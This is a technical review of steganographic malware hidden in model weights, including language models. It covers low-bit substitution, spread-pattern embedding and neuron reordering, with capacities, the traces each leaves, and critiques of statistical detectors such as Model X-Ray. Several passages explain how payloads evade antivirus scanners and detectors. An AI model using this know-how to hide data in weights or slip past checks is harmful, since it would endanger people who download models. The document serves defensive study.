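Lossless compression removes the redundancy in the exponents without changing any weight. Zhang and colleagues' DFloat11 format gives common exponents short codewords and rare ones long codewords, and packs them into one array. It stores the sign and mantissa bits unchanged in a second array. The 15 language models the researchers tested shrank to 68–72% of their original size. Nikulin's tools can compress a whole model in a similar way for distribution, so scanners may have to handle more such files.

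In the compressed file, the sign-and-mantissa array and the packed exponents both have an entropy close to 8 bits per byte. The sign-and-mantissa array is at about 7.97, and the exponents have little pattern left after efficient coding. Neither array has a low-entropy plane for comparison, so an encrypted region does not stand out on an entropy plot.

In long blocks, the slight bias in the mantissa still helps distinguish weights from random data. A shortfall of 0.03 bits per byte gives a chi-square of about 40,000 over a megabyte, compared with an average of 255 for random data. The array sizes can also be checked, since the second array needs exactly one byte per weight and the packed exponents normally take about a third as much space. The most direct test is to decompress the tensor and examine the restored weights. If their exponents have an entropy near 2.6 bits, the data are weights.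 An encrypted archive passed off as a compressed tensor would decode to nonsense or fail to decode.

### Zero bits left by conversion

Some weight files contain much less information than their format allows. When a tool converts a BF16 model to FP32, it fills the 16 extra mantissa bits with zeros. The first two byte planes then have an entropy of 0 bits per byte instead of 8, and the entropy of the whole file is about 4.1 bits per byte instead of 7.4.

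Conversion is common enough to appear in compression statistics. *ZipNN* (2024) rearranged the bits of several FP32 models so that the first group of bytes held only exponents and the remaining groups held the sign and mantissa, from the highest bits to the lowest. It then compressed each group separately.

| Model | Exponent | Sign and first 7 mantissa bits | Next 8 mantissa bits | Last 8 mantissa bits |
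|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec | 33.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| T5 Base | 34.6% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 33.9% | 95.6% | 37.5% | 0% |
| CLIP | 33.1% | 100% | 45.9% | 13.4% |

Each percentage is a group's compressed size relative to its original size. Wav2Vec, a speech model, looks like an ordinary FP32 file. T5 Base, a text model, has the pattern of a file converted from BF16. XLM-RoBERTa, another text model, fits a conversion from FP16, whose 10 mantissa bits would extend into only three of the eight bits in the third group, or 37.5%. CLIP matches images with text, and its figures fit a mixture in which 13.4% of the weights are true FP32 and the rest came from FP16. The third group would then compress to 13.4% + 86.6% × 3/8, or 45.9%.

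Anything an attacker writes into such zero bits is easy to see, even if it is encrypted, because even one nonzero value among millions of zeros needs an explanation. T5 Base has about 400 megabytes of this empty space, so it could hold a large payload without affecting the model's accuracy.

The check becomes harder if the attacker fills the low bits of every weight, because the file's entropy is then 7.4 bits per byte, the same as for a model trained in FP32. A defender has to know from the model's history that the low bits should be zero, or find the BF16 original. Partial filling is easier to judge. When a legitimate file mixes zero and nonzero low bits, as CLIP does, the nonzero bits would normally fill whole tensors, whereas a payload may stop in the middle of one.

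Further training in FP32 also fills the zero bits. If the training changes the weights only slightly, they remain close to their old BF16 values, and their low 16 bits cluster near all zeros or all ones. Encrypted data would spread evenly over all 16-bit patterns. This difference disappears after longer training.

Rounding leaves one more trace, in the upper half of the number. Most tools that produce BF16 round each weight to the nearest available value, and the steps between values are half as large just below a power of two as just above it. The rounding thresholds that Zhu and colleagues derive imply that an exact power of two receives weights from a range only three-quarters as wide as the next value's, so a mantissa of seven zeros should be about a quarter rarer than the pattern that follows it. Weights that were never rounded to BF16, including those converted by cutting off the low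 bits, have no such dip in their first seven mantissa bits. The dip could therefore identify a file converted by rounding, even after someone has filled all its low bits. This prediction comes from the arithmetic of rounding, and how clearly the dip shows in real models remains to be tested.

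## Ways of writing data into the weights and the traces they leave

Encrypted data can replace the lowest bits of FP32 weights without changing any entropy reading. Researchers have also hidden data by adding faint patterns across many weights, and by rearranging a model's neurons without changing any weight's value. Replacing bits stores by far the most data, but converting the model to a smaller number format usually destroys the payload. A pattern spread across many weights can survive the conversion but stores perhaps a thousandth as much. Rearranging neurons stores about as little, and no test based only on the weights' values can detect it.

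### Replacing bits in each weight

In the best-known result for this approach, Wang and colleagues hid 36.9 megabytes of malware in AlexNet in 2021. The conditions were favourable because the network only had to sort pictures of clothing into ten classes, which takes far less capacity than AlexNet has. They replaced three of the four bytes in every weight of a neuron, so each neuron in their preferred layer held 12 kilobytes. They could alter 2,285 of the layer's 4,096 neurons this way, hiding 26.8 megabytes, before accuracy fell by a full percentage point. To reach 36.9 megabytes with the same loss of accuracy, they froze the altered layer and retrained the rest of the network. Retraining helped only in a version of the network with batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values passing between layers.

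Wang and colleagues also tested ready-made networks, without retraining them, on ImageNet, a task with 1,000 classes. VGG-19, a 548-megabyte network, kept its accuracy of 74.2% with 12.8 megabytes of malware inside. The accuracy of MobileNet, a 13.6-megabyte network, fell from 71.9% to 39.7% with 3.4 megabytes of malware inside.

This method leaves an obvious trace. In an altered weight, the fourth byte, which holds the sign and most of the exponent, can take only two values, one for positive numbers and one for negative. The weight's magnitude therefore always lies between 1/128 and 1/32. In an ordinary neuron that Wang and colleagues examined, about 5% of the 2,048 weights were smaller than 0.001, whereas an altered neuron has none that small. The altered neuron's fourth byte plane also has at most 1 bit of entropy instead of the usual 2.6 to 2.7. A defender who plots each neuron's exponents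 would see the difference immediately.

None of the 58 antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a site that runs many scanners on an uploaded file, flagged the altered models. Such engines mostly look for known byte sequences, and this method splits every sequence into three-byte pieces.

In *EvilModel 2.0*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) raised the embedding rate from 20.73% to 48.52% and built 550 altered models from ten networks and 19 malware samples. Half substitution, the variant that changes the weights least, keeps the first two bytes of each weight and replaces the other two. A weight of −0.01176 then stays between −0.01172 and −0.01178, whereas replacing three bytes can take it anywhere from −0.0078 to −0.0312. BF16 keeps the same two bytes as half substitution, so truncating the weights to BF16 removes the whole payload and gives the same model as truncating the clean original.

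In 2026, Foundjem and colleagues measured how the damage grows with the number of bits replaced. They wrote two real malware files into the lowest 4, 8, 16, 19, 21 or 23 mantissa bits of four transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Two of the models classify text as positive or negative, and two classify images. All four use FP32 and have at most about 125 million weights.

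Replacing up to 16 of the 23 mantissa bits in each weight made a negligible change. Foundjem and colleagues measured the length of the vector of changes relative to the length of the vector of weights. This ratio was at most 0.07% with 16 bits replaced, 0.5% with 19 and 8.5% with all 23. They call 19 bits the start of a transition because accuracy began to suffer there. But the largest drop in accuracy at any number of bits was 0.78 percentage points, a net loss of four correct answers in a test of 512 examples.

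These tests do not show what happens when a payload fills a model. The larger malware file, a program of about 9 megabytes, needs roughly 4.5 million weights at 16 bits each, or about 5% of the 85 million weights the researchers used in BERT, one of the text models. An attacker who filled the remaining weights at 19 or 23 bits each would change the model much more. The smaller file, a 134-kilobyte script, had almost no effect on accuracy at any depth. Foundjem and colleagues link the difference to the program's higher entropy, but the program is also 67 times as large, and size alone could explain the result.

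An encrypted payload erases the slight excess of zeros in ordinary mantissa bits, which roughly halves with each lower bit. The table gives the figures for weights that follow a bell curve. The largest change is relative to the power of two at or just below the weight's magnitude:

| Low bits replaced in FP32 | Largest possible change | Usual share of zeros in the highest replaced bit |
|---|---|---|
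| 16 | 0.8% | 50.07% |
| 19 | 6.2% | 50.6% |
| 23 | Almost 100% | 58% |

In a matrix of 16.8 million weights, such a share varies by chance by only about 0.01 percentage points. If a payload filled the matrix to a depth of 19 bits, the missing excess would be easy to see. At 16 bits it would be much harder to see, because real weights may depart from a bell curve by enough to obscure so small a difference. A payload in a small part of the matrix would be harder to see at any depth.

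One variant of this approach changes no weights. In StegoNet's sign-mapping (2020), the extractor has a list of positions where the signs of the weights already match the payload's bits. Wang and colleagues call the method impractical because the list would be huge. Since the weights are the same as in the clean model, the list must contain at least as much information as the payload. A defender can find no trace in the weights and has to look for the list, which an attacker would probably keep with the extractor.

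### Less room in 16-bit and quantised models

A shorter mantissa leaves fewer bits that an attacker can change harmlessly. Replacing the single lowest bit of a BF16 weight can move it as far as replacing the lowest 16 bits of an FP32 weight. The table applies this comparison to a model with seven billion weights:

| Format | Low bits replaced | Largest possible change | Room for a payload |
|---|---|---|---|
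| FP32 | 16 | 0.8% | 14 GB |
| FP32 | 19 | 6.2% | 16.6 GB |
| FP16 | 3 | 0.7% | 2.6 GB |
| FP16 | 6 | 6.2% | 5.3 GB |
| BF16 | 1 | 0.8% | 875 MB |
| BF16 | 3 | 5.5% | 2.6 GB |

If the transition that Foundjem and colleagues found at 19 bits in FP32 depends on the size of the change, it should come at about six bits in FP16 and three in BF16. They tested neither format, but they calculated that five bits per weight in an FP16 version of BERT would hold 53 megabytes.

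Replacing the lowest bit of BF16 weights may also leave a clearer trace than the same change in FP32, because it would erase the dip that rounding is predicted to cause in the number of weights whose mantissa is seven zeros. That mantissa and the next one up differ only in the last bit, so encrypted data in that bit would make them equally common. In a matrix of 16.8 million weights, the dip should be a shortfall of more than 40,000 weights, far more than chance would produce.

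In *MEASER*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several hiding methods on four language models with 4 to 13 billion weights: two versions of Llama 2, ChatGLM3 and Qwen3. They used 12 real malware programs, 6.65 megabytes in total, as payloads. Low-bit substitution reduced the models' performance by less than 1%, and the researchers recovered the payload without error from unchanged files. After any of four common kinds of quantisation, 46% to 50% of the recovered bits were wrong (guessing would get 50% wrong). Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and can merge them into the model, had the same effect.

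Tan and colleagues also replaced more and more bits in a single layer. In most layers, performance held until they replaced the eleventh bit from the bottom, then fell sharply. This fits the layout of FP16, which has 10 mantissa bits, so the eleventh bit belongs to the exponent. A language model can apparently tolerate random mantissas throughout one layer, but it may not tolerate them in every layer.

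An attacker can also write data directly into a model that is already quantised. When Tan and colleagues altered one layer at a time, they could use one bit of each 4-bit weight or three bits of each 8-bit weight before performance dropped sharply. Changing even one bit per weight across the whole model did serious damage, so the capacities they report, up to 25.0% and 37.5% of the model's size, apply only to a single layer. One layer of the smaller Llama 2 has about 202 million weights, which leaves room for about 25 megabytes in the 4-bit version and 76 megabytes in the 8-bit version.

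That is still enough for most malware. It also qualifies StegoNet's finding that heavily compressed models have no spare capacity, which came from image classifiers much smaller than a single layer of Llama 2. The codes in a quantised model are already close to maximum entropy, so a payload in them may be harder to notice than one in BF16 weights, even though each bit of it damages the model more.

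### Spreading each bit over many weights

MaleficNet (Hitaj et al., 2022) uses a technique from mobile telephony that lets many phones share one frequency. Each phone's signal follows its own pattern, and a receiver that knows the pattern can pick that signal out of the mixture. The attacker gives each payload bit a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, with one entry for every weight in a large group. The attacker then multiplies the pattern by a small strength factor, γ, and adds the result to the weights to encode a 1 or subtracts it to encode a 0.

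Someone who knows the pattern can multiply each weight by its entry and average the results. The faint changes all add up in the same direction, while the ordinary weights mostly cancel out:

average = ±γ + noise, where the noise is typically about σ/√N.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the weights and N is the number of weights in the group.

If σ is 1/64, or 0.0156, and γ is 0.0005, each weight moves by about 3% of its typical size, too little to stand out from the natural differences between weights. With 10,000 weights in the group, the noise is about 0.00016, so the signal is 3.2 times as strong as the noise. A reader with the pattern would get about one bit in 1,500 wrong. MaleficNet therefore uses an error-correcting code, whose redundant bits let the reader repair a limited number of errors.

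The same averaging protects the payload when someone changes the model. If a user sets a random half of the weights to zero, the signal in the example falls from 3.2 to about 2.3 times the noise. The reader then gets about one bit in 80 wrong, which a suitable error-correcting code can still repair. Fine-tuning changes the weights in ways unrelated to the secret pattern, so most of its effect cancels out too. In *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, Wood and Stringer (2026) wrote a small MaleficNet payload into a matrix of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, and shuffled the matrix's four blocks. When they could still read the payload, at least two blocks had stayed in place, so half of the matrix could be enough.

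Spreading takes many weights. A one-megabyte payload has eight million bits, so giving each bit its own group of 10,000 weights would require a model with 80 billion weights. An attacker can use fewer weights by letting the patterns overlap, so that each weight carries part of many bits. With 100 overlapping patterns, the typical change to a weight in the example grows tenfold to 0.005, about a third of the size of a typical weight.

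This drawback probably explains MaleficNet's poor results in the tests by Tan and colleagues. On a scale where 100% means unchanged performance, the four language models scored less than 0.2% with a MaleficNet payload inside. The researchers had overloaded the models by writing the malware into them repeatedly, and a small payload would do less damage. The payload survived every test without any bit errors, including 4-bit quantisation and fine-tuning.

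Adding patterns also makes the distribution of the weights slightly wider. In the example, a single pattern raises the standard deviation by 0.05%, and 100 overlapping patterns raise it by 5%. Ordinary layers differ from one another by more than that, so a defender who doesn't know the original width learns little from measuring it. The trace is clearer where the defender knows what the values should be. A pattern would turn the exact zeros of a pruned matrix into small nonzero numbers, and it would fill the empty low bits of a model converted from BF16 to FP32. An attacker can avoid both traces by leaving such weights unchanged.

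Tan and colleagues designed MEASER to keep this durability while damaging the model less. It spreads each bit over six weights, adds error correction, and uses the largest weights in one layer, because a small change alters them proportionally least. It then moves each chosen weight to the nearest even-numbered point on a grid to store one bit value, or to the nearest odd-numbered point to store the other. In the tests, every payload survived without error and the models scored between 97.4% and 99.9%.

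The published settings do not fully explain this success. For a 16-bit weight, the grid step is only twice the gap between neighbouring values, and quantisation to 4 bits moves most weights much further than that. Data in large weights may survive better, but at six weights per bit the 12 malware programs together would need about 320 million weights, and the layer in the smaller Llama 2 has only 202 million. Another group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the perfect recovery rates.

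The grid also leaves a trace that Tan and colleagues do not discuss. With those settings, the last mantissa bit of every altered weight is 0, whereas in ordinary weights it is 1 about half the time. A defender could check the last bits of the largest weights in each layer for a strong excess of zeros, which would need an explanation.

*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares a low-bit mark and a spread mark in the same models. In the paper's scenario, an attacker supplies a malicious add-on for model-training software. When training ends, the add-on writes the secret training settings, such as the learning rate, into the weights, and the attacker reads them after the owner publishes the model. The settings take up only 14 bits. The low-bit mark stores each bit in one weight, while the spread mark stores each bit across 1,024 weights.

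The researchers embedded the spread mark in language models ranging from DistilGPT-2, with 82 million weights, to Llama 2 with seven billion. Across 57 runs they read it without error, and the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by at most 0.0024. They then modified the models in several ways:

| Change to the model | Low-bit mark | Spread mark |
|---|---|---|
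| Setting the low bits to zero | Lost | No errors |
| Storing the weights in BF16 | Lost | No errors |
| Pruning up to half the weights | Lost | No errors |
| Further fine-tuning | Lost | No errors |

The size of the changes explains the first two results. The low-bit mark depends on differences of about one millionth, while neighbouring BF16 values near 1/64 are about 120 millionths apart, so saving Qwen2.5 in BF16 rounded the mark away. Rounding also disturbs each weight of the spread mark, but the errors mostly cancel over 1,024 weights. A defender can remove the low-bit mark with almost no effect on perplexity, since setting the low bits to zero changed it by less than 0.02%.

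The pruning result is weaker evidence for spreading. Rahaman and colleagues removed the smallest weights first, but they had placed the spread mark in the largest weights and the low-bit mark in small ones. The spread mark would therefore have survived pruning better even if each of its bits had occupied a single weight. The fine-tuning result is also hard to judge, because the paper describes the additional training as 200 epochs in one place and 200 steps in another. An epoch is a full pass through the training data and usually takes many steps.

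A 14-bit mark is also far smaller than a program. At 1,024 weights per bit, a model with seven billion weights could hold about 855 kilobytes, and less after error correction. Rahaman and colleagues found nothing when they checked the marked models with BAIT, a scanner that searches a model's replies for signs of hidden triggers. BAIT examines behaviour, so this result does not show whether the weights contain a statistical trace.

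### Storing data in the order of neurons

A model can also carry data in the order of its neurons. Take a small network with a hidden layer of three neurons. Its output is

y = v₁f(w₁·x) + v₂f(w₂·x) + v₃f(w₃·x),

where x is the input, wᵢ is the row of weights leading into neuron i, f is a fixed function, and vᵢ is the weight leading out of the neuron. Swapping two neurons means swapping two rows in the first matrix and the two matching entries in the second. The sum contains the same three terms in a different order, so the output stays the same.

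Suppose the three rows are A = (0.1, 0.5), B = (0.3, 0.2) and C = (0.4, 0.9). The attacker and the extractor agree on a standard order, such as sorting the rows by their first number, which gives A, B, C. They can then number the six possible orders:

| Order of the rows | Number | Hidden bits |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 00 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 01 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 11 |
| C, A, B | 4 | Not used |
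| C, B, A | 5 | Not used |

To hide the bits 10, the attacker saves the rows in the order B, A, C. The extractor sorts them to recover the standard order and identifies which arrangement the file contains, without needing a copy of the original model.

A matrix with n different rows has n! possible orders, where n! is 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n. The order can therefore carry log₂(n!) bits, rounded down to a whole number. For large n this is approximately

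log₂(n!) ≈ n log₂ n − 1.44n + ½ log₂(2πn).

The order of three rows can carry 2.58 bits, which gives two whole bits. Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion weights, has 14,336 interchangeable neurons in each of its 32 layers. Their order can carry 177,267 bits per layer, or about 22 kilobytes.

Wood and Stringer turned this principle into a hiding method called PermaNet. It also reorders the channels that carry information from one layer to the next. Every layer has to use the same order of channels, so this adds only about 5 kilobytes in Mistral 7B. The neurons within the layers provide almost all the room:

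| Model | Neurons in each group | Groups | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 5,632 | 22 | 173 KB |
| Mistral 7B | 14,336 | 32 | 714 KB |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2,880 | 768 | 2.8 MB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53,248 | 126 | 12.0 MB |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2,880 | 4,608 | 16.7 MB |

GPT-OSS 120B can hold more hidden data than Llama 3.1, which is more than three times its size, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 36 layers has 128 experts, and an attacker can reorder the neurons of every expert separately. Wood and Stringer calculated the capacities of the two largest models without running them. Mistral 7B can hold only 714 kilobytes, about one part in 20,000 of the file, but that is enough for many malicious programs.

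Wood and Stringer tested the full capacity of Mistral 7B with a 703,718-byte animated GIF, which they padded to 714,470 bytes. They saved the reordered model as a safetensors file and recovered the image exactly.

In exact arithmetic, the reordered model would behave identically, but computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Wood and Stringer ran the original and the altered Mistral model on 500 sentences. The two models chose the same most likely next token (a word or part of a word) at 98.70% of positions. An ordinary 8-bit version of Mistral agreed with the original at 98.43%, so users would be unlikely to notice the difference. When they repeated the comparison on a randomly reordered TinyLlama in FP32 instead of BF16, the agreement rose to 100%, which confirms that rounding was the cause.

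PermaNet moves weights within their tensors without changing their values. Each tensor's name, shape, histogram, exponent entropy and byte-plane entropies stay the same, as does the length of the file. An antivirus program cannot find the payload's bytes because the file does not contain them. An extractor calculates them from the order of the rows.

The order of the rows is the only trace, and a defender usually has no reason to expect one order over another. Wood and Stringer assume that every order is equally likely in a clean model. Common training practice supports this assumption, because developers normally draw the starting weights of all neurons in a layer from the same random distribution, and training then treats the neurons alike.

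Some mixture-of-experts models may be exceptions, because developers sometimes build them by copying the layers of an ordinary model several times and training the copies further. Matching neurons in different experts would then start in the same position and might stay similar. If an attacker reordered the neurons in each expert separately, this alignment would disappear, but its absence would be suspicious only if the defender knew that the developer had built the model this way.

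A defender with a reference copy can see immediately that the same rows appear in a different order. The cause may be innocent, since some conversion tools reorder the rows of attention matrices. These tools do so in a fixed way that the defender can reproduce. Wood and Stringer also mention earlier work that reordered neurons to watermark a model so that its owner could later recognise copies.

PermaNet is much more fragile than a spread pattern. The extractor has to sort the rows exactly as the attacker did, and quantisation or pruning can change the values that determine the order. Wood and Stringer acknowledge that their method survives neither. Many people run quantised language models, and a payload hidden this way in the original release would not reach them.

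### Capacity and traces compared

The capacities below are for a model with seven billion weights unless the table names another model.

| Family | Capacity | Trace | Test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution of three bytes in FP32 | 36.9 MB in a 178 MB AlexNet | Altered weights all lie between 1/128 and 1/32 in magnitude | Exponent histogram for each neuron |
| Substitution of the lowest 16 bits in FP32 | 14 GB | Almost none if encrypted; lower entropy if not | Entropy of the low byte planes; comparison with a reference copy |
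| Substitution of the lowest bit in BF16 | 875 MB | Rounding dip probably disappears | Counts of mantissa patterns |
| Substitution in 4-bit weights | About 25 MB in one layer of Llama 2 | Little or none in the entropy of the codes | Comparison with a reference copy quantised in the same way |
| Spreading over 1,024 weights per bit | About 855 KB before error correction | Slightly wider distribution; changed values where zeros should be | Check of known zeros; comparison with a reference copy |
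| Spreading on a grid (MEASER) | Depends on how many large weights the layer has | Last mantissa bit is 0 in altered weights | Count of last bits among the largest weights |
| Ordering | 714 KB in Mistral 7B | Order of neurons only | Comparison of rows with a reference copy |

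## Statistical detectors for altered weights

A statistical detector computes a score from the weights in a file and compares it with a threshold to classify the file as clean or altered. It doesn't need a trusted copy of the model, but building it requires examples of both clean and altered weights, and real altered models are scarce. The Mir2k trojan isn't an example, because it was stored after the last tensor and left the weights unchanged. Researchers therefore embed malware in clean models themselves. A detector trained on these models may learn to recognize only one hiding method, or even only one payload.

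Models also differ in size and layout. Weight number 500 in one architecture has no counterpart in another, so a detector must either handle only one architecture or summarize every model in the same format.

The earliest detectors used summary statistics of the weights. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Steganalysis of neural networks based on parameter statistical bias*, argued that all hiding methods known at the time bias these statistics, and trained classifiers to detect the bias. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration-based Steganalysis for Neural Network Steganography*, targeted small payloads. They fine-tuned the suspect model to create a substitute for the missing reference copy, then compared the statistical moments of the two sets of weights, such as their average and spread. This method requires a training run for every file, which takes little compute for a small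 image classifier but a lot for a large language model.

*Steganalysis of Neural Networks Based on Symmetric Histogram Distribution* (2023) classifies an image network by its output probabilities rather than its weights. The method targets data embedded in a model during training. It would be poorly suited to detecting low-order-bit substitution, which hardly changes the outputs.

### Detectors trained on 40,000 tiny networks

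Gilkarov and Dubin (2023), in *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks*, first tried to build one detector for all models. When that failed, they trained detectors for a single architecture, using existing collections of tiny image classifiers with about 2,000 FP32 weights each. The collections covered four image tasks, and one collection supplied about 40,000 networks for training. Gilkarov and Dubin made altered copies of every network by replacing the lowest *n* bits of each weight with malware, for every *n* from 1 to 23.

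They tried three kinds of input. One was the error of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild the weights of clean models and should do worse on altered ones. Another was the set of adjustments that a training step would make to the weights if the input were blank. The third was simply the weights themselves, and it worked best. These are the accuracies of the better of two classifiers on that input, where guessing would score 50%:

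| Bits overwritten | CIFAR10 | MNIST | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 23 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 18 | 86% | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| 17 | 50% | 93% | 76% | 39% |
| 16 | 24% | 47% | 44% | 16% |
| 8 | 13% | 12% | 15% | 13% |
| 1 | 12% | 11% | 15% | 12% |

The detector is reliable only when the payload takes up more than half of each 32-bit weight.

The bottom rows are strange, because a detector that is wrong 88% of the time would be right 88% of the time if someone reversed its answers. The likely cause is how the researchers split the data. Every clean network had an altered twin, and at one bit per weight the two are almost identical. If the split was random, with 80% of the networks used for training, a test network's twin was in the training set 80% of the time. A classifier that had memorised the twin would give the test network the same label, which is always wrong.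 It would guess in the other 20% of cases and get half of them right, for an overall accuracy of 10%. The other classifier, a random forest, scored 10% on all four tasks at one bit. The low scores therefore show that the classifiers memorised individual networks, and are weak evidence about whether anyone could detect a payload at those depths.

The high scores have another weakness. Gilkarov and Dubin wrote the same malware into every network, starting at the same weight, so each overwritten weight received the same low bits in every altered copy. A classifier could learn those bits without learning anything about hidden data in general.

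An attacker also has good reason to stay below 18 bits. Gilkarov and Dubin (2024), in *Model X-Ray*, measured how often well-known image classifiers were right after malware had filled all their weights to a given depth:

| Network | Clean | 16 bits | 20 bits | 21 bits | 22 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 74% | 74% | 71% | 55% | 9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71% | 70% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| InceptionResNetV2 | 80% | 80% | 78% | 68% | 4% |

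The damage is far worse than in the tests by Foundjem and colleagues, whose payloads filled only part of each model. Altering sixteen bits does almost no damage, and the first detectors had already failed at that depth.

### How Model X-Ray works

Model X-Ray turns the weights of any FP32 model into a picture of fixed size and then uses methods from image recognition that need very few examples. It works in five steps:

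1. The program splits each weight into its four bytes. The weight 0.15625 gives 62, 32, 0 and 0.
2. It treats each byte as the brightness of a grey pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. All the first bytes form one square, all the second bytes another, and so on, which gives one square for each byte plane.
3. It joins the four squares and shrinks or enlarges the result to 100 by 100 or 256 by 256 pixels.
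4. An image network learns to place each picture at a point in an abstract space. Every training example consists of three pictures: a reference, another of the same kind, and one of the opposite kind. Training moves the first two closer together and the third further away. Three clean and three altered models provide 36 such combinations.
5. For a new file, the program compares the distance to the average position of the clean training models with the distance to the average position of the altered ones. In an example that Gilkarov and Dubin give, a model lies 0.27 from the clean average and 0.56 from the altered one, so the program calls it clean. A variant uses the nearest single training model instead of the averages.

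Gilkarov and Dubin tried two image networks, a small one designed to learn from single examples (here called the one-shot network) and SRNet, designed to find data hidden in photographs.

### Results by number of overwritten bits

With six training models, the one-shot network matched the earlier detector on the tiny networks at 18 bits and above. Between 8 and 18 bits, where the earlier detector mostly failed, the one-shot network was right 85% to 100% of the time.

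The lower limit of 8 bits may arise because the training and test networks again contained the same malware. Once the payload fills the lowest byte, the fourth square is the same picture in every altered network, about 45 pixels wide and barely distorted by resizing, so the detector only had to recognise that picture.

The tests on well-known image classifiers were harder. Gilkarov and Dubin trained on MobileNet, MobileNetV3Large, NASNetMobile and an altered copy of each. They tested on five other architectures with up to 10 million weights, and on fourteen with 10 to 100 million weights and a different payload. The table gives the better image network's average accuracy on clean and altered models together:

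| Bits overwritten | Five smaller architectures | Fourteen larger architectures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55–65% | – |
| 3 | 60% | – |
| 4 | 70% | – |
| 5 | 80% | – |
| 6 to 15 | 100% | At least 70% |
| 16 to 23 | 100% | 100% |

This is a large improvement over the first detectors, and it holds for architectures that were not in the detector's training data. At two bits per weight, which corresponds to an embedding rate of 6%, the detector did little better than chance, although the paper's abstract reports success at that rate.

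Each row also comes from detectors trained and tested on the same number of bits, which a defender does not know in advance. Gilkarov and Dubin therefore also scored each detector across all 23 depths, counting shallow payloads more heavily and making clean models half of the total. The best average was about 85%, from SRNet trained on four bits. A detector could reach that score while flagging up to 30% of clean models.

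The small number of clean models also limits these results. The researchers repeated the training 50 times, changing only the starting values and the order of the examples, but the smaller test set still had only five clean networks. A detector that raises no false alarms on those five could still have a false alarm rate as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Payload texture or disturbed weights

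Gilkarov and Dubin took their payloads from MalwareBazaar, a site where researchers share malware samples, and repeated them until they filled the model. Program files contain many zero bytes and repeated patterns, which a detector could have learned to recognize in the low bits. Encrypting the payload would defeat such a detector.

In weights that follow a bell curve, the highest of the six lowest mantissa bits is 0 more than half the time, but by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. A detector would need hundreds of billions of weights to tell so small an excess from chance, and the smaller test networks had at most 10 million. SRNet was still right every time at six bits, so it must have used something other than the missing excess of zeros.

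The picture format would make texture easy to see. A model with four million weights gives squares of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, which shrink to 50 by 50 in the smaller format. If the shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, each final pixel is the average of 1,600 bytes. For random bytes, the expected average is 127.5, and the average of 1,600 of them rarely differs from that by more than four. Malware with many zeros would make the square visibly darker, but encrypted malware would leave it the same grey.

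Another possible explanation is that some of the clean networks had unusual low bits, for example zeros left by a conversion, in which case any payload would show up, encrypted or not. Repeating the test with random bits as the payload would show which explanation is right. Gilkarov and Dubin planned to use random payloads only for models with more than 300 million weights, and none of their test models was that large. Until someone runs this test, their results are evidence only that Model X-Ray finds unencrypted malware in FP32 image classifiers, and an attacker can easily encrypt a payload.

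### The test on spread payloads

Gilkarov and Dubin also tried their detectors on MaleficNet, which adds a faint pattern to many weights instead of overwriting bits. They had trained the detectors only on models with overwritten bits, so this tested whether the detectors respond to disturbed weights in general. The test set had one clean copy each of DenseNet121, ResNet50 and ResNet101, and 13 copies containing various malware programs. The best detector in their table scored 80%.

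That looks worse than no detector at all, since answering "altered" every time would be right for 13 of the 16 models, or 81%. But the published scores cannot be plain shares of 16 models. Such shares come in steps of 6.25 percentage points, and the six scores in the table are 80, 80, 79, 71, 67 and 64%. All six fit a different calculation, which averages the accuracy on the three clean models with the accuracy on the 13 altered ones and cuts off the decimals. A detector that passes all three clean models and catches 8 of the 13 altered ones gets

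(100% + 61.5%) / 2 = 80.8%.

If Gilkarov and Dubin averaged this way, always answering "altered" would score 50%, so 80% is a real improvement. But the detector missed five of the 13 altered models. It classified 11 of the 16 models correctly, fewer than the 13 that always answering "altered" would get right.

The selection of detectors weakens the result more than the averaging does. Fifty runs at each of 23 depths produced about 1,150 trained versions of the one-shot network alone. Gilkarov and Dubin kept those that reached at least 60% on the MaleficNet models, then listed the ones that did best on overwritten bits. Tossing a coin for each of the 16 models would score 80% or more 3% to 4% of the time, or about 40 times in 1,150 attempts. The 13 altered models are also not independent, because seven are versions of the same ResNet101.

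All six listed detectors were trained on payloads of one to three bits, and Gilkarov and Dubin suggest that this made them sensitive to very small changes. They may be right, but this detector was chosen by its score on a test and has not yet been shown to work on new models.

### Language models and shorter number formats

Model X-Ray works on FP32 weights, but most current language models use 16 bits or fewer. For FP16, Gilkarov and Dubin propose making the picture from only the last byte of each weight, which holds eight of the ten mantissa bits. They leave 8-bit and 4-bit models to future work. The same method could work for BF16, but the detector would need new training examples.

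Tan and colleagues appear to have published the only test on large language models. They tried Gilkarov and Dubin's first method on their own MEASER payloads, and it detected nothing, even when the payload used the lowest available bit position. This is weak evidence against statistical detection in general, because the method had already failed at shallow depths on the tiny networks it was designed for. Tan and colleagues also found that extracting the method's features from billions of weights took too much computation. They recommend focusing on the largest weights in each layer, where MEASER puts its data.

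### Bit ratios and chi-square tests

A defender can look for an unencrypted payload without training a model by using the bit-ratio test, which measures how often one bit position holds a 1. In each of the lowest bit positions of ordinary FP32 weights, the expected share of 1s is 50%, with a standard deviation of 50/√N percentage points over N weights. For 10,000 weights that is half a percentage point, so a payload with only 45% ones would put the share ten standard deviations off. At one bit per weight, 10,000 weights hold only 1,250 bytes of malware.

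The chi-square test does the same for whole bytes. It should give about 255 for the lowest byte plane of an FP32 tensor. If the lowest bytes of 4,096 weights held ordinary program code, the result would be in the thousands.

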